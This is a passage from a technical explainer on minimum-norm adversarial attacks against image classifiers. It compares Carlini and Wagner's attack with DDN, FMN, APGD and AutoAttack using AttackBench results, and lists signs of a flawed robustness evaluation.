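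For each image, they took the smallest distance that any implementation had found. They then plotted robust accuracy against the budget, both for these smallest distances and for each implementation's own distances. The area under such a curve is small when the attack finds small distances. From the areas they computed a score called optimality:

optimality = (a · ε₀ − A) / (a · ε₀ − A*)

Here a is the network's accuracy on unchanged images, A is the area for the attack under test, and A* is the area for the smallest known distances. Both areas run from 0 to ε₀, the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. (AttackBench prints the robust accuracy at ε₀ in place of a, but that is zero by definition. Scionis and colleagues print the formula correctly.)

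For the five images, ε₀ is 0.90, and each area equals the mean distance. The weaker attack's mean is 0.47, so its optimality is (0.90 − 0.47)/(0.90 − 0.43), or 91%. The score depends heavily on the most distant image. If the fifth image were at 1.90 instead of 0.90, the same mistake on the third image would give an optimality of 97%. An optimality of 95% therefore doesn't mean the distances are within 5% of the best known ones, which may themselves be too large.

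### How the newer attacks search

**DDN** ("decoupled direction and norm"), the 2018 attack by Rony and colleagues, uses the gradient only to choose the direction of the change. It shortens the change after a success and lengthens it after a failure, so it needs no constant c. On the four-pixel image, the nearest L2 adversarial example is at a distance of 0.341. Suppose the search has reached the right direction at a length of 0.40 and adjusts the length by 5% at each step. It then tries 0.38, 0.361, 0.343 and 0.326. The last one fails, so the length goes back up to 0.342. Every step tests an image close to the boundary, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack may run thousands of steps with a value of c too small to succeed.

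**FMN**, the "fast minimum-norm" attack, applies a similar rule to L0, L1, L2 and L∞. It sets a maximum distance and keeps track of the nearest adversarial example found so far. After a success, it lowers the maximum towards or below that example's distance, and after a failure it raises the maximum. These adjustments get smaller as the search continues. Scionis and colleagues built a related attack, APGDmin, which makes its first estimate of the distance by treating the network as linear. On the four-pixel image, this estimate would be exact, at 1.6/√22 = 0.341 for L2 and 1.6/8 = 0.2 for L∞.

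**AutoAttack** tests each image at one fixed perturbation budget and reports only whether the classifier still labels it correctly. It runs four attacks in turn. The first two are versions of APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that halves its step size and returns to the best image so far when progress stalls. One version uses cross-entropy and the other a rescaled logit margin. The third attack, FAB, searches for the nearest class boundary. The fourth, Square, tries random changes without using gradients, so it can succeed where gradient masking stops the others.

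Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack to work without any tuning. It has no constant c to compensate for unusually large or small logits, and they were concerned that an extreme rescaling could, in principle, hide the gradient of the plain margin. So they divided the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, as Rony and colleagues also did in their 2020 attack. Dividing by the gap between the two largest wouldn't work, because that gap equals the margin while the correct class has the largest logit, so the ratio would stay at 1 and have no gradient.

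Cinà and colleagues ran fixed-budget attacks such as APGD at ten budgets to compare them with minimum-norm attacks. The first L2 budget was 1. They halved it after each success or doubled it after each failure until they had one budget that succeeded and one that failed, then searched between the two. For an image whose nearest adversarial example is at 0.35, the first three budgets would be 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the remaining seven would narrow the range to about 0.002. The ten runs together had to fit within the 2,000 passes.

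### Where Carlini and Wagner's attacks stand

None of Carlini and Wagner's attacks reached the top five in AttackBench for any distance. DDN came first for L2 on both datasets, and versions of APGD came first for L∞. The table shows the L2 results on the five CIFAR-10 networks, with implementations of Carlini and Wagner's attack in the first five rows. Each figure is the optimality in per cent, followed in brackets by the success rate with unlimited distortion if that was below 99%.

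| Implementation | Undefended | Certified defence | Adversarial training for unseen attacks | Gradient obfuscation | Adversarial training with data augmentation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 (88%) | 81.3 | 79.0 (95%) | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
| CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 (76%) | 95.2 | 61.2 (60%) | 95.5 | 78.3 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 84.8 | 46.6 (72%) | 88.6 | 58.0 (37%) | 68.8 (61%) | 69.4 |
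| Torchattacks | 65.3 | 60.3 (73%) | 44.8 | 69.3 (51%) | 84.4 (73%) | 64.8 |
| DDN, for comparison | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |

(AdvLib is a PyTorch library of attacks that Rony maintains.)

On the undefended network and the one trained with data augmentation, the three best versions of the L2 attack were within 2.5 points of DDN. On the certified network, the best version was 28 points behind DDN. An old L2 result on an ordinary network is therefore probably roughly right if the search was thorough. A result on an unusual defence needs checking with a second attack.

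The limit on passes puts Carlini and Wagner's attack at a disadvantage. Carlini's default settings allow 90,000 gradient steps, or about 180,000 passes, which is 90 times the limit. Cinà and colleagues shortened both the search for c and the individual runs to fit the limit. Their results show how efficient the attack is, but not how close it would come with its full search. The limited comparison is still the relevant one for someone testing a large network, because the full search may take too much computation.

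The L∞ attack did much worse. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox version averaged 62.5%, slightly below the 62.9% of the fast gradient sign method, which takes only one step at each budget. Its longest test also took 2,314 seconds, compared with 626 for the top-ranked attack. AdvLib's version had almost the same average, pulled down by one network. It scored between 61% and 95% on the other four. On that one it succeeded on every image but scored 0.6%, so its adversarial examples there were almost useless for measuring distance.

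AttackBench gives no results for the L0 attack. On ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues ran only 9 of the 42 L2 implementations, leaving out some that had done poorly on CIFAR-10. None of the five best on ImageNet was an implementation of Carlini and Wagner's attack. Chen and colleagues' attack, which combines Carlini and Wagner's loss with an L1 penalty, came fifth for L1 on both datasets.

#### Two cautions about the scores

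The published optimality scores for failed attacks don't fit the definition of optimality. On the undefended network, Torchattacks' version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward pass. It was counted as succeeding on 5.2% of the images, presumably the ones the network already misclassified. An attack that changes nothing should have an optimality of 0, but the published figure is 66.2%, higher than the 65.3% for Torchattacks' version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which succeeded on every image. Scores for implementations with low success rates are therefore probably too high, and so are the means that include them. The comparisons are most reliable where both attacks succeeded on nearly every image.

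Some of the people who built AttackBench also helped develop several of its top attacks. Rony worked on DDN, Pintor and Biggio on FMN, and Cinà on σ-zero, which came first for L0. This overlap is a reason to look for confirmation from other groups, but it doesn't invalidate the ranking, since the code is public and an outside attack, APGD by Croce and Hein, also did very well.

### Combining several attacks

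No attack in AttackBench found the smallest known distance for every image, so a tester can do better by running several attacks and keeping the nearest adversarial example for each image. The combined result can't be worse than that of any single attack used. For example, if one attack finds distances of 0.35 and 0.70 for two images and another finds 0.55 and 0.60, the combination gives 0.35 and 0.60.

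Scionis and colleagues looked for the best combination of attacks for a limited number of passes. Starting with no attacks, they repeatedly added whichever option raised average optimality the most per extra pass. The options included longer runs, random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong classes. They chose the combinations on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others.

They did not include Carlini and Wagner's attack among the seven methods they considered, so the study doesn't show whether it would have added anything. They did include two of its successors, DDN and the augmented Lagrangian attack that Rony and colleagues introduced in 2020. The final L2 combinations used the augmented Lagrangian attack but not DDN, although DDN had been the best single L2 attack in AttackBench. An attack that is good on its own adds little to a combination if the other attacks already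 find adversarial examples just as close to the original input.

With 12,000 passes per image, the L2 combination gave a robust accuracy on the 13 test networks that was on average 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's at the standard budgets. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack gave 20.3% and the combination gave 15.5%, so AutoAttack had overestimated that network's robustness by nearly five points. Under L∞, AutoAttack remained better by 0.2 points on average.

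Scionis and colleagues also compared whole curves, and their combinations did better than AutoAttack on most networks under all three distances that AutoAttack covers. This comparison is less certain because they measured AutoAttack at only ten budgets per network and drew straight lines between the results. Where the true curve falls below those lines, this makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. Their combinations also contain only gradient attacks and, as they acknowledge, can't reliably test a defence that obfuscates gradients.

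### Differences between libraries

AttackBench shows that the choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. On the network with adversarial training for unseen attacks, the CleverHans version of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack had an optimality of 95.2% and the Torchattacks version 44.8%. Both succeeded on every image, so the difference did not appear in their success rates.

One cause is how an implementation uses its passes. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox computes the gradients of the two logits in the margin separately, which takes two backward passes when one would be enough. On the undefended network, its version of the L2 attack made 475 forward passes and 1,524 backward passes per image, while the CleverHans version made 1,000 of each. The toolbox's attack therefore tried about half as many altered versions of each image within the same limit.

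*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) highlights a fall in optimality from 90.9% to 26% between two libraries' versions of an attack under L1 on CIFAR-10. The attack is APGD, not Carlini and Wagner's. The paper attributes the higher figure to AdvLib, but in AttackBench it belongs to the original code, and AdvLib's five scores average about 81%. The 26% belongs to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which by default starts APGD from five random points instead of one. Restarts usually strengthen an attack, but here they weakened it because the number of passes was fixed and the extra starts used them up before the attack had tried smaller budgets.

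The choice of loss can matter just as much. On ImageNet under L2, the original APGD code had an optimality of 36.2% and AdvLib's version had 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used cross-entropy while AdvLib used the rescaled margin. They didn't test the effect of the loss separately, so other differences in the code may also have contributed.

AttackBench may overrate some libraries. It records the nearest adversarial example found at any point in a search, but some of their programs return only the last image. A tester who uses such a program directly can get larger distances than the program's score suggests.

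### Signs of a failed attack

Someone reading a robustness claim can check for the following signs, some of which require running the attack again.

1. **The attack fails on some images even with unlimited distortion.** With no limit on distance, every failure is a failure of the search. In AttackBench, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox version of the L2 attack succeeded on only 37% of images for the network with gradient obfuscation, while Foolbox's version succeeded on 99%. The remaining 63% are not evidence of robustness. (A maximum κ or a limit on the change can cause legitimate failures, so remove both before applying this test.)

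2. **The distances fall when the search gets longer.** Double the number of steps and run the attack again from several starting points. If the distances fall noticeably, the first search stopped too early. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran APGD under L1 on 700 ImageNet photographs. One run fooled the network on 88.7% of them, and the best of five runs on 92.4%. If the distances stay the same, the search may still be stuck, so this test can expose a poor search but can't prove a good one.

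3. **The attack used one fixed c.** No single c suits every image. A value that is too large is harder to notice than one that is too small, because the success rate may still be 100%.

4. **The attack took too few steps.** Fifty or a hundred steps can leave black pixels almost unchanged under the tanh substitution. A report should give the number of steps for each c and the number of values of c, since "1,000 iterations" could mean either one search of 1,000 steps or ten searches of 100.

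5. **The tester didn't round the pixel values.** Rounding can undo an attack, especially one that makes small changes to a large image. Without it, the distances may describe images that no ordinary image file can store.

6. **A tighter limit makes the attack more successful.** Every image that meets the tighter limit also meets the looser one, so a perfect attack could never do better under the tighter limit. Shirian and colleagues attacked a vision transformer with APGD under a fixed L1 budget and succeeded on 63.5% of images. When they also limited the change to each colour value to 32/255, the success rate rose to 78.8%. The first search had therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 15% of the images.

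7. **The tester clipped the changes after the attack had finished.** Clipping removes part of the change without letting the attack make up for it elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, Shirian and colleagues limited each value's change to 16/255. FMN succeeded on 3.8% of images when they clipped its finished examples and on 91.9% when they applied the limit during the search. For APGD the figures were 46.7% and 92.2%. Xu and colleagues' clipped test of feature squeezing has the same weakness.

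If a report leaves out the library, the number of steps or the details of the search over c, a reader can't tell whether a large distance comes from a robust network or a weak attack. The most useful check is to run DDN or APGD on the same images and keep the smaller distance for each image.
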